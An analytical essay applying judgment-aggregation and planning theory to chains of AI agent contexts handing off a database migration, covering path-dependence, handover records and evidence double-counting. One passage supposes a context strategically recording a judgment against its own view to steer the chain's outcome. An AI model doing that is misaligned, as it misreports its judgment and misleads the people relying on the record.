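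List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, turns the idea that the past should win into an exact procedure. It applies to an agent, which may be an individual or a group, and a finite list of propositions together with their negations. For each proposition the agent has an initial leaning, which is the answer it would give if it considered that proposition by itself. The propositions then come up in some order, and the agent works through them as follows:

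1. Start with nothing accepted.
2. Take the next proposition, φ, and check whether the propositions accepted so far entail φ or entail not-φ.
3. If they entail one of these, accept it, whatever the agent's leaning.
4. If they entail neither, follow the leaning. Add φ if the agent leans towards it, and otherwise add nothing.
5. Repeat until the list runs out.

List calls this a priority-to-the-past process. Its outcome is always consistent because the set of accepted propositions starts empty, and the agent adds a proposition only if it follows from the set or if its negation does not follow from the set. Neither kind of addition can make a consistent set inconsistent.

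The guarantee covers only consistency, so the accepted propositions could all be false. The outcome may also depend on the order of the questions, which List calls path-dependence. In one of his examples, a single person leans towards four claims: young people should be free to plan their lives after school; if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable; national service reduces youth crime; if so, it is justifiable. The person rejects national service if the questions about freedom come first, but if the questions about crime come first, the person accepts it and denies that young people should be free to plan their lives. Both arguments are valid and start from premises the person finds plausible.

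List's first main result gives the exact conditions for this:

- Two orders can lead to opposite verdicts, φ in one and not-φ in the other, if and only if the agent's leanings are jointly inconsistent.
- If the leanings are consistent, order can still affect whether the agent accepts φ or leaves it open. This happens if and only if the agent leans towards some propositions but not towards something they imply.

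The first condition makes sense because inconsistent leanings always contain one consistent group that implies φ and another that implies not-φ. Whichever group is considered first determines the judgment on φ. The theorem applies to leanings from any source, including a person, a committee or a chain, as long as they stay the same when the order of consideration changes.

His second main result is about groups, and it is more pessimistic. Suppose that every member has complete and perfectly consistent views, and that a fixed rule, such as majority voting, turns the members' answers on each proposition into the group's leaning. List shows that no such rule can always make the order irrelevant if three conditions hold:

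- **Universal domain.** Members may hold any combination of views that is rational in itself.
- **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so the group's leaning depends on how many say yes and not on who they are.
- **Completeness.** The process reaches a verdict on every proposition.

The list must also contain at least two independent propositions and their conjunction. The theorem implies that under any such rule, order will matter for some sets of views, but not necessarily for all.

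### The second server

Suppose that three linked questions come up in the billing job. P is that the old system stays readable during the move, so that staff can look up bills. Q is that the move ends by Friday. R is that the firm buys a second server. One machine can serve the staff or run the move at full speed, but not both, so the second server is needed if and only if P and Q both hold. All the contexts accept this link, and the record contains it from the start. If the harness asked each context all three questions separately, it would get these answers:

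| | P: stays readable | Q: ends by Friday | R: second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | No | No |
| C2 | No | Yes | No |
| C3 | Yes | No | No |

Each row is consistent. But if C1 settles P, C2 settles Q and C3 settles R, each by its own view, the record will contain P, Q and not-R. Together these contradict the link, although any two of them could be true together.

A majority vote would have avoided the contradiction here. It gives P, not-Q and not-R, which is what C1 and C3 think. The contradiction comes from letting different contexts make the final decision on questions that depend on each other, whereas in the court it came from voting.

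Under priority to the past, C1 accepts P and C2 accepts Q. By the time C3 considers R, the record already entails it, so C3 has to accept the second server. The chain now accepts R, which all three contexts reject. This does not yet show that the chain has a mind of its own. List describes a similar case in which three ministers all oppose a tax rise, but vote two to one in each case to commit the government to more spending on education, health and defence. The government then cannot consistently avoid the tax rise.

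If each context keeps the same question but the chain takes R first, then P, then Q, C3 rejects the server. C1 can still accept P, because the old system can be readable without a second server as long as the move can run late. But not-R and P entail not-Q, so C2 has to give up the Friday deadline. The result is not-R, P, not-Q. If Q comes before P, the chain keeps the Friday deadline and gives up the readable system. The three contexts hold the same views throughout, and each set of entries is consistent.

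Priority to the past also depends on the link being recorded early enough. Suppose the contexts accept P and Q and reject R before anyone has written the link down. When the link comes up, the record entails that it is false, so the chain has to reach the consistent but absurd conclusion that one machine can do both jobs.

### Which results apply to a chain

The first result applies to the example. When the same context always handles a given question, the chain has a definite leaning on that question, which is that context's view. With C1 on P, C2 on Q and C3 on R, the leanings are yes, yes and no. These are inconsistent given the link, so List's theorem predicts that some change of order will reverse a verdict, and this happens in the example.

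The second result doesn't apply directly, because a chain of this kind violates anonymity. On P, C1 and C3 say yes and C2 says no. If C1 and C2 swap answers, there are still two votes for yes and one for no, so a rule that treats members equally must give the same result. But C1 is on duty for P, so the chain now leans towards no. List's theorem also assumes that the group uses the same rule for every proposition, whereas this chain follows C1 on one question and C2 on the next.

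Newer work has the same limitation. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the problem from yes-or-no questions to numerical estimates, and mention combining several AI agents' inputs as one place where it arises. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's first two figures multiply to the third. But the median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion in total, and the first two multiply to only €2,756 billion. Using averages instead of medians doesn't fix this. Their impossibility theorem again assumes that the rule treats all evaluators equally.

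A chain can still make the same sort of mistake. C1 might record that 90,000 payments remain, and C2 might record that each takes 0.2 seconds. Together these imply five hours of work, but C3 might tell the firm to expect eight. The theorems about equal members don't explain this mistake when each context handles a different question.

The theorem in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) fits the chain much better. It concerns groups that give some members the final say on particular questions, usually because they are experts. In the paper's example, half of a climate committee are experts on whether emissions are above a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above it would cause warming. The first half think emissions are above the threshold but won't cause warming. The second half think emissions are below the threshold but would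 cause warming if they were above it. If the committee follows its experts on both questions, it has to conclude that there will be warming, which every member denies.

Dietrich and List show that this is a general problem. No procedure can always give consistent results if members may hold any consistent and complete views, at least two members each have the final say on some question, and the group accepts whatever all its members accept. This holds only if the questions are connected closely enough. P, Q and R are, because any two of them can conflict given some answer to the third. If the billing chain decides the questions in the order P, Q, R, it follows C1 and C2 where they have the final say but overrides the unanimous view about the server. If it uses the order R, P, Q, it keeps the unanimous view but overrides C2's judgment about Friday.

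Even without the requirement about unanimity, C1, C2 and C3 can't each have an unconditional final say on one of these questions. Dietrich and List prove that a procedure can respect everyone's rights, whatever views they hold, only if every combination of the rights holders' answers is consistent. "Yes, yes, no" is inconsistent here, so at least one context has to give up its final say when the others' answers already determine the answer to its question.

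It isn't obvious that the chain should respect unanimity, though. C1 rejects the server because it thinks the move won't end by Friday, but C2 is responsible for judging that and may have read something that C1 hasn't. C2 rejects the server because it disagrees with C1 about keeping the old system readable. So each rejection depends on disagreeing with the context responsible for one of the premises. Contexts that run the same model may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. Dietrich and List leave the general choice open, since for factual questions it depends on how competent the members are and how independent their judgments are.

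### Who is on duty

List's model varies the order of the questions while keeping the agent's leanings fixed. In a chain, the leanings can also change when a different context answers. Suppose the order is still P, Q, R, but C3 handles Q and C2 handles R. C1 accepts P and C3 rejects Friday, so the second server is unnecessary. The firm no longer buys it, even though the questions, their order and each context's views are the same.

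C1 and C3 have the same views, so exchanging them makes no difference. This leaves three cases:

| On duty for P, Q, R | Result if R comes last | Result if Q comes last | Result if P comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C2, C3 | P, Q, R | P, not-Q, not-R | not-P, Q, not-R |
| C1, C3, C2 | P, not-Q, not-R | P, not-Q, not-R | P, not-Q, not-R |
| C2, C1, C3 | not-P, not-Q, not-R | not-P, not-Q, not-R | not-P, not-Q, not-R |

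Order matters only in the first row, where the leanings conflict. The leanings in the other two rows are consistent, so order makes no difference there, as List's theorem implies. But the result still changes between rows, so a chain can pass every reordering test even though its result depends on which context got which question.

The bottom row is probably the worst of the four results. The old system becomes unreadable, the move misses its Friday deadline, and the firm doesn't get a server. Every context wanted to keep the old system readable, meet the deadline, or both, and one machine could have achieved either goal. The record is consistent, so a check for contradictions would find nothing wrong.

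Changing the order of the questions will often change which context answers each one. If the harness moves R to the front and runs C1, C2 and C3 in their usual sequence, C1 rejects the server, C2 rejects the readable system, and C3 rejects Friday, which gives the bottom row again. A tester who compared only this run with the original might attribute the difference to the order alone, although a different context now answers every question. To separate the two effects, the tester has to vary the order of the questions and the contexts that answer them independently.

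A context's leaning can also change. As with the invoices, it depends on random sampling and on what the context has read, which may include the answers to earlier questions. List's theorem applies only once the leanings are fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that a real chain will have the same leanings on the next run.

This gives some power to whoever writes the plan. A planner who wants the second server can schedule P and Q before R, and one who wants to save the money can put R first. *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (List 2004), the published version of the model, includes vulnerability to this kind of agenda setting and to strategic voting among its main results. A context could in principle do something similar to strategic voting. If C1 cares most about avoiding the server and expects C2 to insist on Friday, it can record not-P against its own view,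 which makes the server unnecessary. C1 can't see C2's answer, but it runs the same AI model and might guess well.

### Ways of dealing with a conflict

Priority to the past is the simplest remedy. It always keeps the record consistent and protects the work of earlier contexts. List thinks it most plausible when the questions are settled in order of logical or evidential priority, when the law requires respect for precedent, or when reversing a decision would be too costly or damage credibility. The first condition suggests settling P and Q before R, because P and Q are the reasons for or against buying the server.

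The order matters even more when some of the questions are factual. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives the example of a government that accepts that it should take action against a country if and only if that country has weapons of mass destruction. A majority thinks there are no weapons, but a majority also favors action. If the government votes on the weapons first, it has to reject action, but if it votes on action first, it has to infer that the weapons exist. Dietrich and List call the second result more disturbing, because a decision about what to do has determined a judgment of fact. A chain could do the same if one context committed the firm to deleting the old database and a later one inferred from this that the new database must have passed its checks.

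A more basic problem with strict priority to the past is that the chain can never give up a proposition it has accepted. This works in a model where the leanings are fixed and no new evidence arrives, but during a long job, leanings can change and new evidence can arrive. If C3 learns that the licence for the old system expires on Wednesday, it should give up P however firmly C1 accepted it. A chain that always followed List's rule would be consistent but would lack rational unity.

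Revising a premise avoids this. C3 keeps its judgment that the firm doesn't need a second server and reopens P or Q. List mentions a similar priority-to-the-present rule, under which the new leaning stands and the agent revises its earlier judgments to fit, but he doesn't develop it. However, C3 must give up at least one premise to be consistent, and logic doesn't determine which. C3 would choose Q because of its own doubts about Friday, but these may be a poor reason to overrule C2. C2 might also have told the firm's customers that the new system will be ready on Monday. And if every context revises whatever it disagrees with, we are back to the problem that Pettit raised about the party.

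List also discusses three ways for a group to avoid path-dependence, each of which drops one condition of his second result. They need some adaptation for a chain, which already violates one of these conditions without any benefit.

Giving up completeness means that the group accepts a proposition only if it has special support, such as unanimity. The harness would have to put every question to all three contexts instead of only to the one on duty. In the billing case they agree only on not-R, so the chain would conclude that it shouldn't buy a server but reach no decision on readability or Friday. Larger groups can use a threshold below unanimity. Dietrich and List show that, if n members vote and all propositions have the same threshold m, opposite verdicts in different orders are impossible exactly when m > n − n/z. Here z is the size of the largest minimal conflict, which is an inconsistent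 set that becomes consistent if any member is removed. With the link taken as given, P, Q and not-R form such a set, so z is 3. Three contexts must be unanimous, but with ten contexts seven votes are enough. With a threshold of seven, the order can still affect whether the group reaches a verdict at all, and only unanimity prevents this when z is 3.

In List's version, giving up anonymity means dictatorship, where one member's views become the group's views on everything. This sounds worse for a government than for a chain, where it means that one context settles all the linked questions. If C1 decides P, Q and R before it ends, the result is P, not-Q, not-R, whatever order it takes them in. The split chain had already given up anonymity, but a different context decided each question, which doesn't ensure consistency. Keeping linked questions together is easy when the planner can see the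 links in advance and one context has all the relevant evidence. It is less attractive if C1 has to decide about Friday before any context has looked at the invoices.

Giving up universal domain means relying on members' views to have some structure. List's condition is that the members can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Majority voting then gives consistent results, and with an odd number of members these are the middle member's views. The three judges can't be ordered this way, but the three contexts can, as C1, C3, C2, which is why a majority vote worked for them. However, the chain doesn't hold majority votes, so the ordering helps only if the harness changes the procedure to poll the contexts, and C2 and C3 usually don't exist yet when P comes up. The harness could instead start several contexts on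 the same question, but this would take several times the compute, and their views might not line up.

A different solution, from Dietrich and List's work on expert rights, seems better suited to a chain. The conflict between expert rights and unanimity disappears if even one member defers to the others on the questions that belong to them. Suppose C3 reads that C1 accepted P and C2 accepted Q, and adopts both judgments. If C3 is consistent, it will then think that the firm needs a second server. The chain still accepts P, Q and R, but its members no longer all oppose R, and C3 no longer has to write down a conclusion it believes is false. The result would also be consistent if C3 withheld judgment on P and Q, as long as it also withheld judgment on R until the others had decided.

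C3 would defer too much if it adopted every inherited judgment, because it would keep P even after it learned about the licence. A reasonable policy is to settle linked questions in one context where possible, let earlier judgments stand by default elsewhere, and reopen a premise when a later context has evidence that the earlier one lacked. The last part is hard to apply because C3 can't tell from an entry that reads only "P: yes" whether C1 had already taken the expiry date into account.

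## What the handover record must carry

C3 can learn even from an entry with just "P: yes" that the chain has decided the question. Without an entry for P, C3 could contradict the chain and have no way to notice. Pettit's general argument about this problem in *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007) applies even more directly to contexts than to committee members.

### Feedback on what the group already holds

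Most agents are fairly rational because of how they are built. A dog that sees its ball roll behind the sofa looks behind the sofa, without first checking its beliefs for consistency. Pettit argues that groups usually can't rely on their make-up in this way. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A group's judgments come from its members' contributions, and members who each judge sensibly can still give the group inconsistent judgments, as the three judges did.
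2. Under a range of plausible conditions, no voting rule that treats each question separately can rule this out.
3. So somebody has to notice when a new judgment conflicts with the old ones and get the group to change something.
4. Only the members can do this, and they can't notice a conflict with judgments they don't know about.
5. Members who get no feedback on what the group already holds will therefore find group rationality hard or impossible to reach.

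A group can meet this need by taking a straw vote on each new question. The members compare the result with what the group has already accepted, and if the two conflict, they decide which judgment to give up.

Suppose C3 starts without a record and has to decide about the second server. It sees the firm's instructions and both databases, and rejects the server. C3 runs the same model as C1 and C2, so it will agree with them on many questions, but nothing corrects it when it disagrees. Under the billing chain's specification, C3 isn't a member in this case, so the chain has ended. The harness could still block some mistakes, for example by refusing a payment that has no matching customer. But such checks only catch conflicts that a programmer foresaw, and no programmer wrote a check for the server.

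A partial record is harder to detect. Suppose compaction keeps P and the link between the three questions but drops the Friday deadline. P alone doesn't settle whether the firm needs a server, so C3 follows its own view and records "no". C3 has reasoned correctly from everything it read, yet the chain's decisions now contradict each other, and C3 has no reason to look for the missing entry. A short index of every question the chain has settled would help, even if the entries were in another file.

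With a full record, C3 has P, Q and the link, and can work out that the firm needs the server. Pettit's argument supports only the claim that C3 can do this, because feedback makes consistency possible but doesn't ensure that anyone uses the feedback. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found in controlled tests of how AI agents exchange evidence that language models can have difficulty using even complete messages.

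A full record in this sense must contain what the chain has accepted and enough about how these things connect for a later context to work out what follows from them. It doesn't need to contain C1's whole text. Developers already use task lists, such as the one an initial agent drew up from a product specification in an Anthropic experiment. These lists give good feedback on progress but may leave out the connections.

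### Conclusions alone, or with their reasons

The case for recording only conclusions is that they are short. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of how agents' evidence can be traced, describes the central difficulty with memory as a tension between compactness, which benefits agents, and accountability, which requires knowing where each item came from, when it was valid and what it influenced.

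*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a conclusion loses its support. In one of the simulated histories, an agent checks a software library, which passes partly because the model it uses has a valid signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The request doesn't mention the key, and the agent's memory still contains the old pass, which was true when the agent recorded it.

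With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62 per cent of the items whose failure lay further up such a chain. Wang and colleagues then added one field to each verdict, listing the exact items it depended on. Before each new request, software followed these links and marked a passing verdict as unsettled if any item it depended on, directly or indirectly, had failed. The agent then published 0.3 per cent of these items, while making 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

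The ordinary memory also stored the relations between items, but as separate facts that the agent had to find and put together. When the agent saw no entry about the failed item, it published 645 of the 657 candidates it judged from memory alone. When it saw such an entry, it still published 199 of 318. Even when the agent and the model that wrote the memory both had access to the entire store, the overall rate only fell to 25 per cent. So a reason works much better when the record attaches it to the conclusion it supports.

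Timing also matters. The rate rose to 9.4 per cent when the user stated the relations one session before the verdict, and to 22.1 per cent when they did so two sessions after it. In the billing job, C1 should therefore write down the manual's explanation when it records the invoice rule, while the manual is still in its text. These histories were synthetic and their dependencies were explicit, whereas most reasons in a real migration will be stated less clearly. A weaker model that missed dependencies and failures also did much worse. The links took up only about 11 per cent of the store.

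### What a later decision may depend on

One argument against passing on too much is that if C3 can see how strongly C1 favoured each answer, it may start reopening decisions that the chain needs to treat as settled. Peleg and Zamir (2018), in *Judgments aggregation by a sequential majority procedure*, give a precise condition that would prevent this. Their model is a version of priority to the past with a fixed order of questions, in which members vote on whatever earlier decisions leave open. In an earlier version, *Sequential aggregation of judgments* (2017), they have in mind a parliament or cabinet that has to resolve issues as they arrive.

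They call the condition independence of past deliberations. It requires a group to decide a new question the same way in any two possible histories where it made the same decisions on all earlier questions and its members hold the same views on the new one. If D is all the past decisions and v is the members' views on the new question, the new decision must be a function of D and v alone. The members' views on the earlier questions can matter only through the decisions they led to.

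Peleg and Zamir give a rule that violates the condition. When past decisions leave a question open, the group counts how many members' own earlier views imply "yes" and how many imply "no", and votes on the question only if these numbers are equal. Such a group would have to keep a record of how everyone voted on everything.

Peleg and Zamir prove that their majority procedure is the only one that satisfies this condition together with four others. The billing chain violates one of those four, anonymity, so the theorem doesn't tell us which procedure the chain should use. The condition can still apply to the chain, because even a dictatorship satisfies all of these conditions except anonymity when the number of members is odd and at least three.

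For the chain, v is the view of the context on duty. The chain meets the condition if C3's decision about the server depends only on the recorded decisions, including the link, and on C3's own view of the server. C1's private doubts about the Friday deadline then make no difference. Meeting the condition keeps the record short and stops C3 from counting C1's doubts against a deadline the chain has accepted. A tester can check the condition by keeping the decisions and C3's view fixed, changing the views that led to those decisions, and seeing whether C3 decides differently.

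The chain loses some ability to respond to new evidence. Suppose C1 accepted P with a confidence of 0.95 in one history and 0.55 in another, and the record contains "P: yes" in both. C3 then finds evidence that counts 3 to 1 against P. Starting from 0.95, the confidence should fall to about 0.86, and C3 has little reason to reopen the question. Starting from 0.55, it should fall to about 0.29, and C3 should probably give P up. A context that sees only "P: yes" has to treat both cases alike. (Peleg and Zamir's model has no new evidence and no reopening, so this asks more of the condition than they do.)

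The chain can keep reasons and still meet the condition. If it accepts "staff need to look up bills during the move" as an entry of its own, that entry is one of the past decisions, and C3 may use it freely. A note that C1 was only 55 per cent sure is different, because it describes C1's view and not something the chain has accepted. A sensible compromise is to consult such notes only when new evidence gives a context grounds to reopen an entry.

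### Commitments and guesses

The record also has to distinguish what the chain has settled from what a context suspected. Suppose C1 writes "duplicate payments follow the same rule as duplicate invoices" after looking at two examples. If this appears below the rule from the manual, in the same format, C3 may well apply it to thousands of payments.

Confidence alone doesn't distinguish a commitment from a guess. C2 might commit to Friday while only 60 per cent sure, because staff and customers need a date to plan around. It might also be 90 per cent sure that a table is obsolete but not want anyone to delete it on that basis. Later contexts may build on a commitment until someone reopens it, but they should check a guess before relying on it. So the record needs one field for an entry's status and another for its source.

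*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) gives a useful format for recording sources. Each item has an origin (a scan, an inference, a document, a dialogue or a manual entry), a fixed creation time, and a pointer to the evidence. The system stores facts tied to a source separately from inferences that later experience may revise. With this format, C1 could still misread the manual, but C2 would know which document to check.

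A source label can mislead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the text shows that the evidence came from that source. The words "confirmed by the manual" may therefore make C2 more confident even if the manual doesn't support the claim. A page number and a file that C2 can open are better than a label alone, because C2 can use them to check the claim.

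### Who may amend an entry, and on what grounds

The writing model in Wang and colleagues' system follows rules that fall between always deferring to past records and revising them freely. It may lower an earlier verdict when the current session shows that it no longer holds. It may remove an entry only if someone recorded it in error. It may never create a passing verdict by reasoning, since only the verification tool can supply one. The rules are designed to make withdrawing support easier than adding it, because a needless withdrawal usually leads to one extra check, while a false pass can put a broken product on a public site.

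Something similar would suit the billing chain:

- **Instructions.** Only the firm may change them. A context that thinks an instruction is mistaken can add a question for the firm.
- **Observations.** No context may edit the output of a tool. If a new count gives a different number, the context adds the new count with its date.
- **Decisions.** A later context may reopen one if it has evidence that the earlier context lacked, or can show that the earlier context misread its source. Disagreement alone isn't enough.
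- **Guesses.** Any context may revise one, as long as it notes what changed.

C2 can use the rule for decisions only if C1 wrote down what it had read. The rule is also fairly conservative. If C1 had all the evidence and read it correctly but weighed it badly, C2 would still have to leave the decision alone or ask the firm. That seems acceptable for decisions that other people are relying on, but too strict for a choice of file names.

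The harness can enforce some of this by making the firm's instructions read-only and stamping each entry with its author and time. Software can't easily ensure that C2's grounds are good enough, because that is a judgment. Format may help a little. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Anthropic's developers kept their list of features in JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

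An amendment should also leave the old text in place. *PACMI* (2026), a design for agent memory, preserves the original and changes only its state. A memory updated by new evidence becomes "superseded", any claim it supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". Suppose C1 had assumed that the old system's licence lasted all week. When C3 learns that it expires on Wednesday, the assumption is superseded and P needs verification. If the firm has already bought the second server because of P, that decision stays in the record to explain the purchase but no longer guides what happens next.

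A simpler policy is to distrust every earlier verdict whenever anything fails. Wang and colleagues tried this, and it was as safe as following the links but required 32 per cent more checks. The gap would probably grow on a long job with frequent small failures, because the chain would redo most of its work.

### Flagging a conflict

Some conflicts will remain when a context ends, because it lacks the evidence or authority to resolve them. Giving priority to earlier judgments won't help the next context much with these conflicts. In standard logic, contradictory premises imply every proposition, so an inconsistent record would support any answer.

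A useful flag identifies every entry involved. For the server, that means P, Q, "no server" and the link between them, since no two of these conflict by themselves. The flag should also give the evidence on each side and state who can decide and what later contexts should do in the meantime. C2 could write, "Rule 7 may not cover invoices that customers have both paid. Don't post either invoice until the firm answers." Until then, no context should use the rule as a premise for invoices of this kind, though it still applies to ordinary reissues.

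The interim instruction should favour an action the firm can undo. Leaving two invoices unposted for a day is a nuisance, but crediting a customer by mistake and deleting the original is much worse.

### One log, counted three times

Entries that agree can also mislead if they all rest on the same evidence. Suppose C1 wants to know whether the customer records were copied intact. It starts at even odds, a probability of 0.50, and reads the copying program's log, whose contents are four times as likely if the copy is intact as if it is damaged. By Bayes's rule, C1 multiplies its odds by four to get 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and writes "copy intact: 0.80" in the record.

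C2 inherits the probability of 0.80, reads the same log and treats it as new evidence. It multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by four again and gets 16 to 1, or 0.94. C3 repeats the mistake and gets 64 to 1, or 0.98. The chain has learned nothing since C1 read the log, but the apparent chance of a damaged copy has fallen from 1 in 5 to 1 in 65. If the firm had allowed the chain to delete the old records once the probability reached 0.95, C3 would now delete them.

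Each context applies Bayes's rule correctly to what it takes to be new evidence. The mistake arises because C1's entry gives a result without its source. C1 should have written something like "copy intact: 0.80. Started at 0.50. Counted: copy log of 3 March, 4 to 1." When C2 opens that log, it sees that C1 has already counted it and stays at 0.80. If C2 instead runs an independent comparison of the two databases that favours an intact copy 3 to 1, it multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by three, reaches 12 to 1, or 0.92, and adds the comparison to the list.

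The list also lets a context remove evidence. If C3 discovers that the log came from a test run, it can divide the odds by four and return to 0.50 (or to 0.75 if the comparison still counts). If C3 had only the number 0.80, it couldn't tell how much the log had raised it.

In the billing chain, a rule against repetition has to limit the votes per log, however many contexts read it. *MemCo* (2026), a system in which agents share what they learn, counts repeated occurrences of a record within an episode as at most one vote toward promoting that record to shared memory. Under that rule, C1, C2 and C3 would still get one vote each for reading the same log if each context counted as a new episode.

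Evidence that is related but not identical, such as a second log from the same copying program, is harder to weigh. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact answers for a simple case in which a source issues three reports, each of which is right 65 per cent of the time. The table shows the value of three agreeing reports, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. The last column applies those values to a reader who starts at even odds.

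| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Worth this many independent reports | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The instruction "Count each source once" is therefore right for copies, including a log that a context rereads, but it loses information when later reports add something. Shao and colleagues also gave this instruction to four language models. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. GPT-6 Luna followed it closely in only 165 cases, but its answers improved slightly on average. So the record should describe how two pieces of evidence are related, instead of only telling later contexts to ignore repeats.

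Agreement between contexts needs the same care, partly because they run the same model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that agents may also provide much less independent information than their number suggests if they share documents, an upstream tool or an intermediate result. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents who read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added. A later context can then recognise a repeated interpretation and trace what needs correcting if a premise turns out to be false.

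### A specimen record for the billing chain

The record below is what C3 might receive when C2 ends.

| No. | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Instruction, firm.** Move everything, leave every balance as it was, and delete nothing from the old database until the new one passes its checks. Contexts may not edit this. | Fixes the goal and keeps the firm's authority separate from the contexts' judgments. |
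| 2 | **Observation, C1.** The new database holds 4,112 customer accounts. Query and output: counts.txt. | Lets C3 go straight to the payments, or repeat the count if something looks wrong. |
| 3 | **Link, accepted.** The firm needs a second server if and only if 4 and 5 both hold. | Shows that three separate-looking questions depend on each other. |
| 4 | **Decision, C1.** The old system stays readable, because staff need to look up bills. Assumes that its licence lasts all week (not checked). | Tells C3 which news would be grounds for reopening the decision. |
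| 5 | **Decision, C2.** The move ends by Friday. C2 has told customers that the new system opens on Monday. | Shows who relies on the date and what a change would cost. |
| 6 | **Open question.** Should the firm buy a second server? Entries 3, 4 and 5 imply that it should. | Stops C3 from answering as if the question stood alone. |
| 7 | **Rule, C1.** Keep the later of two invoices with the same number. Source: old manual, page 31, on reissues. Disputed for some cases: see 8. | Lets a later context check whether C1 read the manual correctly. |
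| 8 | **Conflict, C2.** Two invoices share a number but show different amounts, and the customer has paid both. Post neither until the firm answers. | Limits the dispute to the cases it affects and gives C3 a safe interim action. |
| 9 | **Estimate, C1.** Customer records copied intact: 0.80. Started at 0.50. Counted: copy log of 3 March, 4 to 1. C2 reread the log and changed nothing. | Prevents C3 from counting the log again, and allows it to remove the log if it proves unreliable. |
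| 10 | **Guess, C2.** Duplicate payments may follow rule 7. Based on two examples. | Gives C3 something to test before it moves the payments. |
| 11 | **Superseded, C2.** "About 60,000 payments remain." Replaced by 90,000 after C2 found a second payments table. | Explains why older plans used a smaller number, so that C3 doesn't restore it. |

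## Whether one context's intentions bind the next

C3 can learn from the record that C2 intended the move to be finished by Friday. But C3 never formed that intention, and C2 has ended and can't hold anyone to it. If C3 would rather take until Monday, it isn't obvious that C2's decision gives it any reason not to. People face a similar question when they decide in the morning to do something that evening. Some philosophers think the morning's decision still has its own authority in the evening, while others think it amounts to advice from an earlier self.

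### Partial plans

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes people as planning agents, who do almost everything as part of a longer activity they have planned in outline. Their plans are partial, settling some questions and leaving others until the planner knows more. A partial plan still poses problems that the planner must solve, rules out some of the solutions, and guides action when the time comes.

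Suppose C1's plan requires every entry in the new database to carry a tracing number that points to its source in the old one, but C1 leaves open how to attach these numbers to the payments. C3 must then find the source of each of 90,000 payments, and it can't use a fast bulk copy because that would lose the numbers. C3 completes the plan by choosing a method that fits the rest of it.

In a companion essay, *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman says plans should be consistent, include the means to their ends, and be stable. Stability is the controversial norm. Reconsidering a plan takes time and carries risks, so it often makes sense to leave a settled question alone. C3 has some reason to do so, because it would have to reread whatever C1 read and might no longer be able to. But Bratman thinks it is stubborn to carry on despite conclusive reason to change course. Plans also have levels,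 so a student who switches from criminal law to tort law still plans to earn a law degree. Likewise, C3 can abandon the plan for Friday and still be carrying out the same migration.

The harder cases involve no new information. In one that Bratman takes from Sartre, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. Neither option is better, and the two values are too different to weigh against each other. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision fits something he cares about, so he governs himself at each moment. Yet Bratman thinks this "shuffling" makes him less self-governing over time, because his later choice is no longer connected to the earlier one.

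A chain can shuffle too. Suppose C1 can arrange the invoices by customer or by date, and neither is better. C1 arranges them by customer, C2 switches to date, and C3 switches back. No context has made a mistake and the record contains no contradiction, but the chain has done much of the work three times.

Temptation raises a different difficulty, because the agent's judgment shifts. You resolve in the morning to have one glass of wine at a party, but at the party you think several would be better. Keeping the resolution seems to go against your current judgment, while dropping it breaks the plan. Bratman answers that you can care about governing your own life over time, and that this concern is part of your standpoint at the party. If it matters enough to you, it can shift your judgment back towards one glass. He distinguishes this concern from a mere liking for tidiness, which would be a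 poor reason to do anything.

Bratman also limits how far a past decision can reach. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are rewarded for deciding to drink something that will make you ill, and the reward arrives before the time comes to drink. Bratman thinks that drinking is not part of governing yourself over time, because the plan extends to a later moment when you would look back and regret having drunk it, whereas you wouldn't regret having stopped at one glass of wine. On this view, C3 has a reason to keep attaching tracing numbers in the billing job, even when the work seems pointless, if whoever checks the balances at the end will be glad of them. But C3 doesn't have a reason to complete a useless step just because C1 planned it.

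### Tied to the mast

Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't steer towards the sirens when he hears them. The plan works, but Bratman calls it self-management over time, not self-governance. Self-governance requires the agent to act from its own standpoint at each stage, and Ulysses doesn't do so while the song lasts.

The firm could get tracing numbers from C3 in either way. In one version, C3 reads that the numbers let an auditor follow each balance to its source, accepts this as a good reason, and attaches them. In the other, the harness rejects any payment without a number. The finished databases may be identical, so a tester would have to change something to tell the two apart:

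- Remove the harness's check. A context that follows the plan for its reasons will go on attaching the numbers, and one that the check alone was holding to the plan will probably stop.
- Remove the reason. If the auditor announces that she will use another method, a context that understood the plan can ask the firm whether the numbers still matter. The check will go on rejecting payments.

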